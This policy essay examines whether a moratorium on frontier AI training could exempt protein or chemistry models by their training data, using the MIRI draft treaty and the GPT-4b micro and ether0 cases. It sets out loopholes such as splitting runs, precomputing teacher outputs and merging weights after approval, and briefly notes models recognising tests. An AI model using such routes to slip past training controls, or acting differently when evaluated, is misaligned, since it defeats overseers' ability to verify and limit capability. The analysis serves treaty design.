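# Exempting scientific AI from a training moratorium: inherited capability through initialization, distillation and merging

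## Exempting scientific AI by its training data

A moratorium on frontier AI training is a proposed rule, usually international, that would forbid developers to train AI models beyond a set scale or level of ability until some safety condition is met. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a November 2026 Nautilus interview with two advocates of a pause. People continue to propose moratoriums, and several proposals make exceptions for science. One possible exception is a data-domain exemption, which frees a model from training limits because its training data come only from a named field, such as protein sequences.

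Training data are only one of the things that go into a model. A developer can also start from an earlier model's weights, train the new model on an earlier model's outputs, or merge the two models' weights after training. If the earlier model was general, meaning that it was trained on broad text or mixed data and could do many unrelated tasks, the "scientific" model may inherit some of its general capability, such as language, reasoning and planning. An exemption could therefore depend on the data used in the last training run alone or on the data used throughout the model's ancestry, and the two rules would exempt different models.

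### Why a moratorium would spare some training

A halt on training with no exemptions would also stop work on new scientific models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a stopgap law that would make AI companies use all their computing power for inference, which means running existing models. Under that law, a company could train neither a successor to its chatbot nor a model of protein folding. The "hardwired pause" that more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026 would have a similar side effect, because it would end production of training-capable chips for perhaps ten years. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of those researchers suggest "internationally governed scientific preserves" where such chips could still run declared, transparent research workloads.

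Broad limits on AI block its benefits along with its risks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) observes that most proposals therefore plan for the limits to end one day. An exemption recovers some of the benefits sooner. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants to prevent superintelligent AI, has carve-outs for safe, application-specific uses such as self-driving cars. LawAI, commenting on a Californian policy report, recommended pairing any threshold on computation with carve-outs and exemptions. Without them, the threshold also restricts harmless work that happens to need a lot of computing. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of climate modelling.

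### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers in that chain that training adjusts, and they determine how the model behaves. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. In rough terms, each training step gives the network a piece of data with something missing, and the network predicts the missing part. A program then compares the prediction with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times.

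AI models process data in small units called tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of one. Biological models use the same architecture, but the primer *AI for Biologists* (2026) explains that their tokens are amino acids, nucleotides or short sequence motifs. A protein is a chain of amino acids, each written as a single letter, so a computer can represent a protein sequence as a string of letters. A model "trained only on protein sequences" was trained to predict missing or upcoming letters in such strings.

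Every training run starts from a set of weights, called its initialization. These are either random numbers, in which case developers say the model is trained from scratch, or a copy of a checkpoint, which is a file of a model's weights saved at one moment. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a paper on small language models, gives an example. Training of its 600-million-weight model stopped at step 154,000 of a planned 240,000, leaving the checkpoint from that step, and later training runs started from it.

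Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model goes through a large dataset and acquires its basic abilities. This is the stage that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, postponed by at least six weeks for its next flagship, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported in December. Fine-tuning is further training of an already pretrained model, generally on less data and for a narrower purpose. (When the second dataset is very large, people tend to call it continued pretraining. The mechanics are the same.)

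The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual multiplications and additions that the chips perform. Common kinds of network need roughly six operations per weight per token, two (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction and about four to work out how the weight should change. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the MIRI draft), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025. The MIRI draft would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

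### Why the test falls on the data

A regulator who wants to exempt a protein model but stop the next chatbot would ideally judge each by what it will be able to do, but nobody knows that before training. Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so limits must apply before training. Once a dangerous model exists, they say, governments have to control its use as well as its development, which takes far more intrusive measures.

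Testing the model afterwards does not close the gap either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper on checking compliance with such a treaty, notes that nobody can currently put an upper bound on an AI's capabilities. A test can show that a model has a skill, but a model may fail only because the testers did not find the right way to draw the skill out. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

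Training data, by contrast, exist before the run begins. A laboratory can list its files, and an inspector can open them and easily tell amino-acid strings from text scraped from the web. Drafters also have a separate reason to regulate data, because a cap on computation alone leaves developers free to improve their models through better data and better algorithms. Scher lists restricting the domains that training data may cover as one possible rule, such as requiring that no more than 5% of a model's training tokens be computer code. A rule allowing only protein data would be an extreme version of this restriction. Scher's example, however, pairs the 5% cap with a ceiling on the finished model's test scores.

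Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took a quite different approach in November 2026, when he called for common limits based partly on perplexity, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so it can be measured only once a model exists.

The data test has real advantages, but it is still a proxy, and people can comply with a proxy while defeating its purpose. Wang and colleagues give the example of the European Union's rules on genetically modified crops, which target crops altered by one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers avoided the rules by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained crops with the traits they wanted, possibly with equal or greater risk to food safety and the environment. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate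 what people do with AI, and would accept technical proxies only where three conditions hold: rules about use are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the benefits of the proxy outweigh its harms. A moratorium against superintelligence arguably meets these conditions, because a rule about use takes effect only once the model exists, but developers could still work around the proxy. Finke warns that companies with money at stake will put great effort into satisfying the wording of the conditions for relaxing an agreement, whatever their intent, and the same applies to exemptions.

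Inspecting files also doesn't prove that those files, and no others, trained the model. Scher says that methods for establishing this need more research before anyone can rely on them. Even if they worked perfectly, there would still be the problem of ancestry, because a model can inherit capabilities from earlier models.

### One declaration, four histories

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory seeks an exemption for a model with 8 billion weights (parameters), which it declares was "trained only on protein sequences". The declared run covers 400 billion amino-acid tokens. By the estimate above, that run would take 6 × 8 billion × 400 billion, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP, enough to need approval under the MIRI draft. Inspectors open the training files and find only amino-acid strings. At least four histories of the model are consistent with those files.

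In the simplest case, the laboratory initialized the network with random weights and trained it on natural protein sequences from public databases, without using any other model. The drafters of an exemption would presumably have this case in mind.

The laboratory could instead have downloaded a general language model with 8 billion weights and used those weights as the initialization. Because amino acids have one-letter codes, a model that can process text can also process protein sequences, so the training run could still have matched the declaration exactly. But the declaration would leave out the general model's pretraining. If that pretraining used 15 trillion tokens of text, it took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly forty times the compute of the run that the inspectors reviewed.

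A general model may instead have acted as a teacher. Developers call this distillation: training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. In ordinary training the right answer at each position is the amino acid that really occurs there. A teacher supplies something richer, a probability for every amino acid that might occur there, and the student learns to match those probabilities. The laboratory can mix the two signals, so that the quantity which training tries to reduce is

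(1 − λ) × (error against the real sequence) + λ × (error against the teacher's probabilities),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.3 the teacher's term carries 30% of the weight in that sum. The files on disk still hold only protein sequences, since the teacher's probabilities can be computed during the run and thrown away. And the student may well have started from random numbers, so "from scratch" would be true of it as well. (A cruder version has the general model write artificial protein sequences for the student to train on. Those too are protein sequences. Scher's list of possible data rules does include limits on which models may generate synthetic data, which would catch this version if inspectors could tell where the sequences came from.)

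The last history is identical to the random start up to the day of approval. Afterwards somebody merges the approved model with a general one, which means combining the two sets of weights by arithmetic, usually with no further training. The simplest recipe takes a weighted average at every position:

new weight = (1 − α) × protein model's weight + α × general model's weight,

with α again between 0 and 1. The two models must have the same internal layout, and a merge can produce rubbish, so this is not a free lunch. It is very nearly free in computation, however. Two multiplications and an addition for each of 8 billion weights come to 24 billion operations, about a trillionth of the declared run. A threshold on training FLOP would not register it, and the original declaration would remain true of the model that the regulator approved, which is no longer the model in use.

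### Three claims that the declaration runs together

"Trained only on protein sequences" can suggest any of the following:

- The final run, meaning the last declared training run before the laboratory submits the model for exemption, used only scientific data.
- No ancestor used other data. The ancestors are the model's lineage: every earlier model that contributed to its weights, whether by copying, by teaching or by merging.
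- The finished model lacks general capability.

None of these implies the next. All four histories contain the same clean final run, but starting from a general checkpoint or learning from a general teacher brings a text-trained model into the lineage, and merging adds one later.

A clean lineage does not prove that the finished model lacks general capability. Inferring a model's abilities from its inputs requires a prediction, and Scher points out that the field has no strong basis for such predictions. For pure protein sequences the prediction looks fairly safe, since it is hard to see how strings of amino acids would teach a model English. It looks much less safe for an exemption that covers "scientific data" in general, because that includes journal articles, laboratory notebooks and analysis scripts, which contain prose, argument and code.

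The inference also fails in the other direction, because a model with a general-purpose ancestor might have lost most of its initial capability by the end of a long training run on proteins. Wang and colleagues still count a general model as general-purpose after it has been fine-tuned for a single prediction task, but they are classifying models for regulation, which doesn't establish what any particular model can do. A rule that requires a model to have no general-purpose ancestor could therefore exclude harmless models, while a rule that checks only the final training run could exempt capable ones. The moratorium is ultimately about capability, although the final run is easier to inspect than either capability or lineage.

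Building on somebody else's model is ordinary engineering, so a developer who doesn't disclose a model's ancestor isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models for DNA, RNA and protein tasks that start from pretrained Qwen3 models, which are general language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think also build on Qwen, according to Lawfare. General models were also the starting point for GPT-4b micro (OpenAI's protein-engineering model) and ether0 (a chemistry model). With older, task-specific AI, a new task usually meant building a new model from scratch, so somebody who learned the field then could easily assume that a narrow model has no ancestors.

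A biologist who fine-tunes a downloaded model on proteins may write "trained only on protein sequences" in good faith, meaning the training her own group did. Someone trying to evade the moratorium would pick the strongest general model available and write the same words. Asking which earlier models the applicant's model derives from would help, but an honest applicant may not be able to answer in full because, as Wang and colleagues note, fine-tuning requires no knowledge of how the original model was built. Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. The checkpoint in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* survives, but the machine that trained it and the cloud account that machine ran in are gone, so anyone who trains from the checkpoint now depends on the developers' own description of what went into it.

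## What the MIRI draft treaty counts as training

The MIRI draft has definitions and numbers, so we can check how it would apply to each of the four histories of the protein model. Scher and colleagues released it in November 2025 as example language for governments, with a commentary on every article. They call the numbers best guesses that need further study.

The draft has carve-outs for particular activities, but none for particular domains of training data. The activities are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and anything else that the Director-General considers safe. The Director-General heads the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which would run the agreement day to day. The United States and China, the initial members of the Executive Council above the CTB, could each veto a carve-out. A carve-out might let a developer exceed the highest training limit under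 CTB supervision, or give a smaller run a presumption of approval.

The 2026 versions don't change this. MIRI's *Summary*, from May, keeps the same limits and describes the carve-outs slightly more narrowly, as covering specialised runs "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes". In July, Scher and colleagues republished the report in the IASEAI conference proceedings with the same abstract.

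An exemption for an activity would cover different models than an exemption for a kind of data. A chatbot trained on the whole web and sold to hospitals is arguably medical technology, while a protein model that an evolutionary biologist trains out of curiosity is not, even though its data is much narrower. To get a carve-out, the biologist would have to persuade the Director-General that her activity is safe, and in that process the Director-General could ask about anything, including the earlier models hers was built from.

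Article VIII also permits and encourages application-specific research, such as work on drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as the research doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. This exempts such work from the draft's restrictions on research, but not from its limits on training runs. A drug-discovery group could therefore study protein models freely but still need approval for a large training run.

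### Definitions and thresholds

Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based methods or by other methods of search or learning. Gradient-based methods, the usual kind, adjust the parameters to reduce error. The definition explicitly includes pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's successful attempts at a task.

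The draft treaty defines pretraining as the run that first optimizes a model's parameters on large datasets, before the model is adapted to a task or domain. Post-training is any later training run. All training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect also counts as post-training.

The limits depend on these categories. The table converts them into amounts of protein data, at six operations per parameter per token.

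| Training computation | What happens above it | Tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model | Tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | The developer must report the run and get approval | 208 billion | 24 billion |
| 10²³ FLOP | Post-training is illegal | 2.1 trillion | 240 billion |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All training is illegal, unless a carve-out applies | 21 trillion | 2.4 trillion |

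A developer doesn't need permission or have to notify anyone for a training run below 10²² FLOP. Above that threshold, the developer must submit all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computation before the run begins. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. They also check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the CTB maintains. During the run, the CTB can ask for checkpoints and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

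Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained below that level with current algorithms not to be dangerous, and because it leaves a margin for better algorithms. They chose 10²² partly because models trained at that scale have so far appeared innocuous. This reasoning is sensible for models that start from random weights, but much weaker for a model that already has general capability when the run starts. The record of models trained with 10²² FLOP in total is not evidence about what another 10²² FLOP does to a model already trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

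### Starting from an older general model

Under the draft, the laboratory in the earlier example would have to report its run of 400 billion amino-acid tokens, but not a run of 208 billion. At roughly 300 amino acids per protein, 208 billion tokens is nearly 700 million proteins, so the laboratory could retrain a general model quite heavily without having to describe the data, the code or the starting weights.

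The commentary on the draft estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week, so a training run of that size would not need a large data centre. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and the draft allows clusters up to that size outside monitored facilities.

The draft handles inherited capability better above the reporting level, because it counts fine-tuning as training and sets a lower cap for older models. Suppose two laboratories train identical 8-billion-parameter networks on identical protein files. One starts from random weights, so its run is pretraining and can use up to 21 trillion tokens. The other starts from a general model that predates the agreement, so its run is post-training and has to stop at 2.1 trillion. The limits differ only because of the starting weights. In this respect the draft already has a rule about lineage, although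 it covers only weights that a developer copies directly.

Inspectors could apply the lower cap only if they knew where the weights came from. The list of what developers must report doesn't mention starting weights or earlier models. However, training code normally includes an instruction to load a starting checkpoint, and the CTB may request any additional documentation it wants, so it could demand a full account of the earlier models a model was built from without amending the treaty. A developer could still lie about where a checkpoint came from, so inspectors would need an independent check, such as re-running part of the declared work, which Article VII allows.

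### Learning from a general teacher

A general model with 70 billion parameters could instead write artificial protein sequences for a smaller model to learn from. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so writing 10 billion tokens would take

2 × 70 billion × 10 billion = 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Training an 8-billion-parameter student on those tokens once would add about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The total would be less than a fifth of the reporting level, so at this size it makes no difference whether the teacher's computation counts.

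Counting the teacher's computation makes a large difference when the teacher uses more compute. Suppose the student trains on 207 billion real protein tokens and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token. The student's training still takes just under 10²² FLOP, which is below the reporting level, but the teacher's share is about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP. The laboratory has to report a run of nearly 3.9 × 10²² FLOP if both shares count, and nothing if only the student's does.

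Teacher inference on its own does not seem to meet the definition of a training run, because it leaves the teacher's parameters unchanged. If a teacher generates a dataset in January for a student that is trained in March, no parameters are being optimized in January. The case is less clear when the teacher runs inside the student's training program. The program uses the teacher's probabilities at each step to calculate the error it reduces, so it would be odd to exclude the teacher's operations from the "computational process". The CTB would face much the same question with reinforcement learning, where the model being trained generates its own attempts. Generating them is inference, but it happens during what the draft explicitly calls a training run.

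On this reading, the laboratory could avoid the larger count by running the teacher beforehand and saving its output probabilities. These are easy to store for proteins because there are only 20 standard amino acids. Twenty probabilities for each of 207 billion tokens, at two bytes each, take up about 8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. The student would learn exactly the same thing, and the laboratory could say that its training run stayed below 10²² FLOP.

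The teacher's pretraining doesn't count toward the student's total either. If developers trained the 70-billion-parameter teacher on 15 trillion tokens, they used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the limit for new models. Once the agreement was in force, nobody could lawfully train that teacher again, but anyone with a copy could use it to train a student. A student that starts from random weights falls under the 10²⁴ limit for pretraining, whereas fine-tuning the teacher itself would fall under the 10²³ limit. A developer who wants to inherit capability from an old general model can therefore use ten times as much compute by distilling it as by fine-tuning it.

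Monitoring the chips would not help much here. The draft lets people go on running existing models, and CTB inspectors would mainly look for signs of large-scale training. Scher and colleagues discuss, among other methods, connecting chips with low-bandwidth cables so that they can run models but can't practically train them. A teacher model could generate protein sequences on those chips all year, which the draft would permit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying whether somebody is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't performing dangerous tasks.

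### Averaging two models

Averaging two 8-billion-parameter models takes 24 billion operations, which a computer finishes in less time than it needs to read the two files from disk. The draft treaty's reporting level is about 400 billion times higher than that operation count.

Averaging models' parameters in proportions the developer picks in advance probably isn't a training run. It changes the parameters, but no step searches for better ones or learns from data. Averaging probably counts as training if the developer tries many proportions, tests each mixture and keeps the best, because that is a search over parameters and the treaty's definition includes "other search/learning methods".

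Even then, the developer would have nothing to report, because testing 1,000 different mixtures on a million tokens each would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a six-hundredth of the reporting level. Even if drafters redefined training to include every merge, merges would still be far too small to report. To catch them, drafters would need a trigger that doesn't depend on computation, such as a duty to notify the CTB whenever somebody changes the weights of an approved model.

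The CTB's power to test models has a similar gap. Article XIII lets it require evaluations of models that come out of declared training or post-training. It could test the protein model when the run ends and correctly find no general capability. If the owner averages the model's weights with those of a general model a week later, the merged model arguably did not come out of declared training, so Article XIII might not cover it.

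### Whether successive runs add up

Article IV sets its limits for "any training run", and the draft has no rule for adding runs together. Under a literal reading, the laboratory with 400 billion protein tokens could split them in half. It would train on the first 200 billion, which takes 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then start a new run from the saved checkpoint and train on the rest. Neither run would reach the reporting level, but the final model would be essentially the same as one from a single, reportable run.

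An inspector could object that both halves belong to one "computational process". The definition includes curriculum training, in which a developer feeds data to a model in planned stages, so a run can evidently have several stages. But the text doesn't specify how long a break must be, or how much the plan must change, before a stage becomes a separate run. Article V forbids governments to break up clusters of chips to escape the monitoring requirement, but Article IV has no matching rule about breaking up runs. The CTB could presumably settle the question by interpretation, though a sentence in an annex would be better.

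The limits on hardware do some of the work that an adding-up rule would do. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, by the estimate in the commentary, so a developer outside the monitored facilities can't build a large new model quickly by stringing together small runs. This protection is real for a model that starts from random weights. It means much less for one that starts from an old general model, since most of the computation is already in the weights. (Developers could also save time by training several copies of one checkpoint on separate small clusters and averaging the results. The draft restricts research into decentralized training methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities, but a ban on research does little about techniques that people have already published.)

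Splitting is less of a problem above the reporting level, because inspectors see every run. A developer who wanted to spend 10²⁴ FLOP on an old model in ten separate runs would need ten written approvals from each government, and an inspector would probably question the repeated runs along the way.

### What the whitelist could do

The whitelist, which specifies the AI methods developers may use, is the draft's best tool against distillation. Scher and colleagues count data generation among the methods that developers use to create frontier models, so the CTB could leave distillation off the list or allow only particular forms, such as learning from a teacher with purely scientific ancestors. Inspectors would look for distillation in the training code. They would also have the training data, including any sequences that a teacher generated and any probabilities that the developer saved.

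A complete ban on distillation would block some scientific work that involves no general model. For example, a research group may want to train a small protein model on the outputs of a large one so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A narrower rule would permit this, but inspectors would again have to trace lineage, because they would need to know what the teacher was and how it was trained. The whitelist also applies only above 10²² FLOP, so it would not affect the smaller examples given here.

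The MIRI draft gives its inspectors considerably more power than *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated text from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book. The companion text has the same limits on computation but no whitelist in its articles on definitions and training. A developer would report to a new International Superintelligence Agency and could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked by giving notice. On the other hand, carve-outs in the companion text would need a two-thirds majority of a 15-member council, while in the MIRI draft the Director-General can authorize one unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes it. An official who has to sign an approval is more likely to ask questions than one who can let a deadline pass, so an applicant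 with an undisclosed teacher model would have an easier time under the companion text.

The CTB could also lower the thresholds if distillation turned out to be more powerful than expected. The Director-General can make an urgent change that takes effect immediately and lasts for 30 days unless the Executive Council extends it. Lowering the reporting level to 10²¹ FLOP would cover the 70-billion-parameter teacher and its student, if the CTB counted both. No practical threshold would cover averaging, because a threshold that low would also cover nearly everything else people do with neural networks.

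### Why older models stay in use

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training, according to the commentary on Article IV. The draft would make it illegal to train such models, but people could keep using the existing ones. Scher and colleagues allow this because developers have openly released the weights of many of them, and governments can't feasibly stop people from using files already on computers everywhere. They think governments can feasibly prevent large modifications, and the lower cap on post-training is meant to do this.

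The authors were also less worried about what those models could do. In August 2025 it was not obvious to them that just running existing models could contribute substantially to creating superintelligence. This judgement may not hold for the models that exist when a treaty takes effect. Each year of delay adds stronger models that people may lawfully use, copy and learn from. The cap of 10²³ FLOP limits what a developer can add to these models but does not reduce what they can already do.

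Because the draft tolerates older models, there is less reason to worry about a model's ancestry, at least within the draft's ordinary limits. If anyone can download and use a general model, a protein model that has inherited some of that capability adds little danger. A laboratory that wants a capable chatbot has no reason to disguise one as a biology project when it can lawfully run the original. The drafters fear an advance beyond existing models, and the limits on computation leave a developer fairly little to make one with.

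An exemption from those limits, however, would let a developer train an old general model much further than anyone else may, and the wording of the draft's carve-outs could allow this. A carve-out may give a presumption of approval to training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the clause does not mention post-training separately. On a literal reading, a laboratory with a carve-out for medical technology could take an openly released general model and get that presumption for a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the cap that would otherwise apply. For larger runs, a carve-out can lift even the 10²⁴ limit.

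The Director-General could refuse to write a carve-out that broad, and the inspectors could still withhold approval. They would decide case by case, with access to the code and checkpoints. A data-domain exemption would replace much of that judgement with a test of the training data, which a general model retrained on protein sequences would pass.

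## GPT-4b micro and ether0, science models built from general ones

OpenAI and FutureHouse, a San Francisco laboratory that aims to automate scientific discovery, have each retrained a general model for science. OpenAI's GPT-4b micro designs proteins, and FutureHouse's ether0 designs molecules. Both developers disclosed the general model they started from, so we can work out how much earlier training a declaration about the final run would leave out. Their documents also give some idea of what research would lose if an exemption required models to start from random weights.

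### GPT-4b micro

OpenAI made GPT-4b micro with Retro Biosciences, a longevity start-up backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) explains that the company initialized the model from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, one of its general models, "to take advantage of GPT models' existing knowledge". It then trained the model mostly on protein sequences, along with biological text and three-dimensional protein structures converted into tokens. For much of the data, the team added context about each protein, such as a written description, related sequences or the proteins it interacts with. A scientist can put the same kinds of context in a prompt and ask for a sequence with particular properties.

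Retro's scientists used the model to redesign two of the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. The natural proteins typically convert fewer than 0.1% of cells. More than 30% of the model's versions of one factor, SOX2, outperformed the natural protein at switching on stem-cell markers, even though they differed from it by over 100 of its 317 amino acids on average. For KLF4, the other factor, nearly 50% of the suggestions were hits. Redesigned proteins produced more than 50 times as much marker expression as the natural ones in laboratory cells. (OpenAI reports that the finding held up across several donors, cell types and delivery methods, but the two partners did the work themselves.)

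We can't tell from these results how much starting from GPT-4o contributed, because OpenAI does not report a version trained from random weights on the same data. It compares the model with older laboratory methods, such as screens in which fewer than 10% of candidates typically succeed, and an expert-guided attempt on KLF4 that produced one hit in 19. OpenAI also attributes some of the model's performance to the dataset, because the added context let the model keep improving with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens. A model trained from scratch could use that dataset too, but it would have to learn the language of the written descriptions from that data alone.

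OpenAI's account gives no parameter count, token count or amount of computation for GPT-4b micro, and reports no test of whether the model can still chat, write code or plan. It also doesn't explain how the team scaled GPT-4o down. Developers can shrink a model by removing parts of it or by distillation. If the team used distillation, GPT-4o would have been a teacher, either in addition to or instead of being a source of copied weights.

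A declaration covering only GPT-4b micro's final training run would list protein sequences, structures and biological text. The biological text would disqualify the model from an exemption for protein sequences alone, but the same data might well pass under an exemption for "biological data", and the declaration would not mention GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research* describes the training data as protein sequences from various species and data on how proteins interact. That is a fair summary of the later training, but nobody could infer from it that the model started from GPT-4o.

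### The five stages of ether0

FutureHouse's ether0 reasons in English and then writes a molecule in SMILES, a notation that represents chemical structures in ordinary characters (ethanol is CCO). Narayanan, Bou and colleagues describe how they built it in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025). They started from Mistral Small, a general model with 24 billion parameters that could already chat and follow instructions, and trained it on 640,730 chemistry problems (577,790 according to the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference). The problems included predicting the product of a reaction, making a molecule more soluble and proposing a molecule with a given formula.

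| Stage | Starting weights | Training material | Other general models involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to reason at length | Mistral Small | 14,021 worked answers | DeepSeek-R1 wrote them; Gemini 1.5 Pro filtered them |
| Seven specialists, trained by reinforcement learning | The model from the previous stage | Related groups of problems | Gemini 2.5 Flash rephrased one group |
| Distillation into one model | Mistral Small again | 186,010 specialist answers, plus the 14,021 worked answers | GPT-4.1 filtered the specialist answers |
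| Reinforcement learning on all tasks | The distilled model | All the problems | Gemini 2.5 Flash rephrased 75% of them |
| Safety training | The model from the previous stage | Refusals of dangerous requests | None named |

DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1% of the chemistry problems in many categories. Narayanan and colleagues kept its wrong answers because they mainly wanted a good starting point for reinforcement learning, and they used Mistral Small to shorten the answers before training. So ether0 learned a way of working through problems from DeepSeek-R1, but few correct answers.

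In FutureHouse's version of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and generally earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then gets a score:

score = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one of four answers is correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If all four are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns practically nothing from the question.

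FutureHouse's model card for *ether0* confirms that the team made the final model by going back to the original Mistral Small and fine-tuning it on the specialists' correct answers. ether0 therefore learned from the specialists' answers but did not inherit their weights. FutureHouse used DeepSeek-R1's worked answers twice, first to train the specialists and then as part of the distillation data for the final model.

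All this took little computation. The reinforcement learning on all tasks ran for 434 steps, with 768 questions per step, four answers per question and at most 4,096 tokens per answer, or no more than 5.5 billion answer tokens in total. At ten operations per parameter per token (six for learning, two for writing the answer and two for comparing it with a reference copy of the model), that is at most about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The same calculation for the specialists gives at most 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. FutureHouse's total for every stage would still be below the MIRI draft's reporting level of 10²² FLOP.

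The hardware would have attracted more attention. The last round of chemistry training used 384 H100 chips for four days, far more than the 16 that the draft allows outside monitored facilities. By the estimate in MIRI's commentary, those chips could have performed about 1.4 × 10²³ operations in that time, a hundred times the sum above. Chips are idle much of the time when a model writes answers one token at a time, so an inspector who looked only at the hardware would greatly overestimate the computation used in training.

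Mistral Small's pretraining took much more compute than all the later chemistry training. If it used 8 trillion tokens, it took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 200 times as much.

### What remained of Mistral Small

In the developers' tests, ether0 beat general models, chemistry models and human experts on problems whose answer is a molecule. It answered 50.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, close to the 52.2% scored by OpenAI's general model o1.

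Narayanan and colleagues report that the intensive reinforcement learning also removed Mistral Small's general chat and instruction-following abilities, including its ability to hold a conversation over several turns. According to the model card, ether0 has poor textbook knowledge and often confuses lysine with glutamic acid when a question uses their names, but it should reason about them correctly when given their structures.

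This model is probably narrow in everyday use, and an evaluator could easily classify it as narrow. But the lost abilities may only be dormant. The developers did not try to restore its ability to converse with a little retraining, and they didn't publish scores on general tests of coding or planning. The model plainly still has some general capability, since it reads English questions and writes out its reasoning in English.

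A declaration covering only the reinforcement learning on all tasks would describe chemistry problems and automatic checkers. It would also have to include Gemini's rephrasing, because that changed the training questions. It would omit Mistral Small, DeepSeek-R1, the seven specialists, and the two general models that filtered the worked answers.

Strictly speaking, ether0's final training run was its safety training, in which FutureHouse taught it to refuse requests for chemicals on the two strictest lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention and questions about making explosives or poisons. An inspector would have to decide whether refusals count as scientific data. If a rule about the final run were applied literally, a laboratory could lose its exemption for adding safety training, while the general models it started from went unexamined.

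### Evidence that a general start helps

In *ether0*, their announcement of the model, Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) explain that they started from a general model because such models already have a lot of latent chemical knowledge in their weights. They expected a small amount of reinforcement learning to turn this knowledge into skill with molecules.

FutureHouse's best evidence comes from predicting reactions. It compared ether0 with the Molecular Transformer, a specialised model that its developers trained on nearly 480,000 reactions from a patent dataset. The Molecular Transformer answered 64.1% of FutureHouse's test questions correctly. ether0 reached 70% after 46,000 training examples, about a tenth as many. FutureHouse also retrained the Molecular Transformer from scratch on FutureHouse's own set of about 60,000 reactions, and that version never exceeded 30%.

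The starting weights are only one possible reason for this big difference. The two models have different architectures, ether0 reasons before answering, and reinforcement learning gives it several attempts at each question. Mistral Small may also have seen some of the relevant chemistry during pretraining. To isolate the effect of the starting weights, the team would have needed an ablation, which removes one ingredient and keeps everything else the same. In this case, they would have trained a copy of Mistral Small's network on the same chemistry data, starting from random weights.

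That copy would almost certainly fail if it went straight into reinforcement learning. A random network writes gibberish, so every answer would be wrong and score zero. The copy would first have to learn enough English and chemical notation to produce an occasional correct answer. A developer could teach it both with a large collection of text, but would then have trained a new language model, which may be general enough to defeat the purpose of the exemption.

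In an ablation, Narayanan and colleagues trained a second model on the same specialist answers, keeping the final molecules but deleting the reasoning. The model trained with reasoning did better on most tasks. The gain was large for proposing molecules with a given formula or functional group, modest for predicting reactions, and unclear for adjusting solubility or completing a partial structure. Language therefore seems to help much more with some chemistry tasks than with others, although this experiment can't separate the effect of language from that of the extra computation that reasoning allows.

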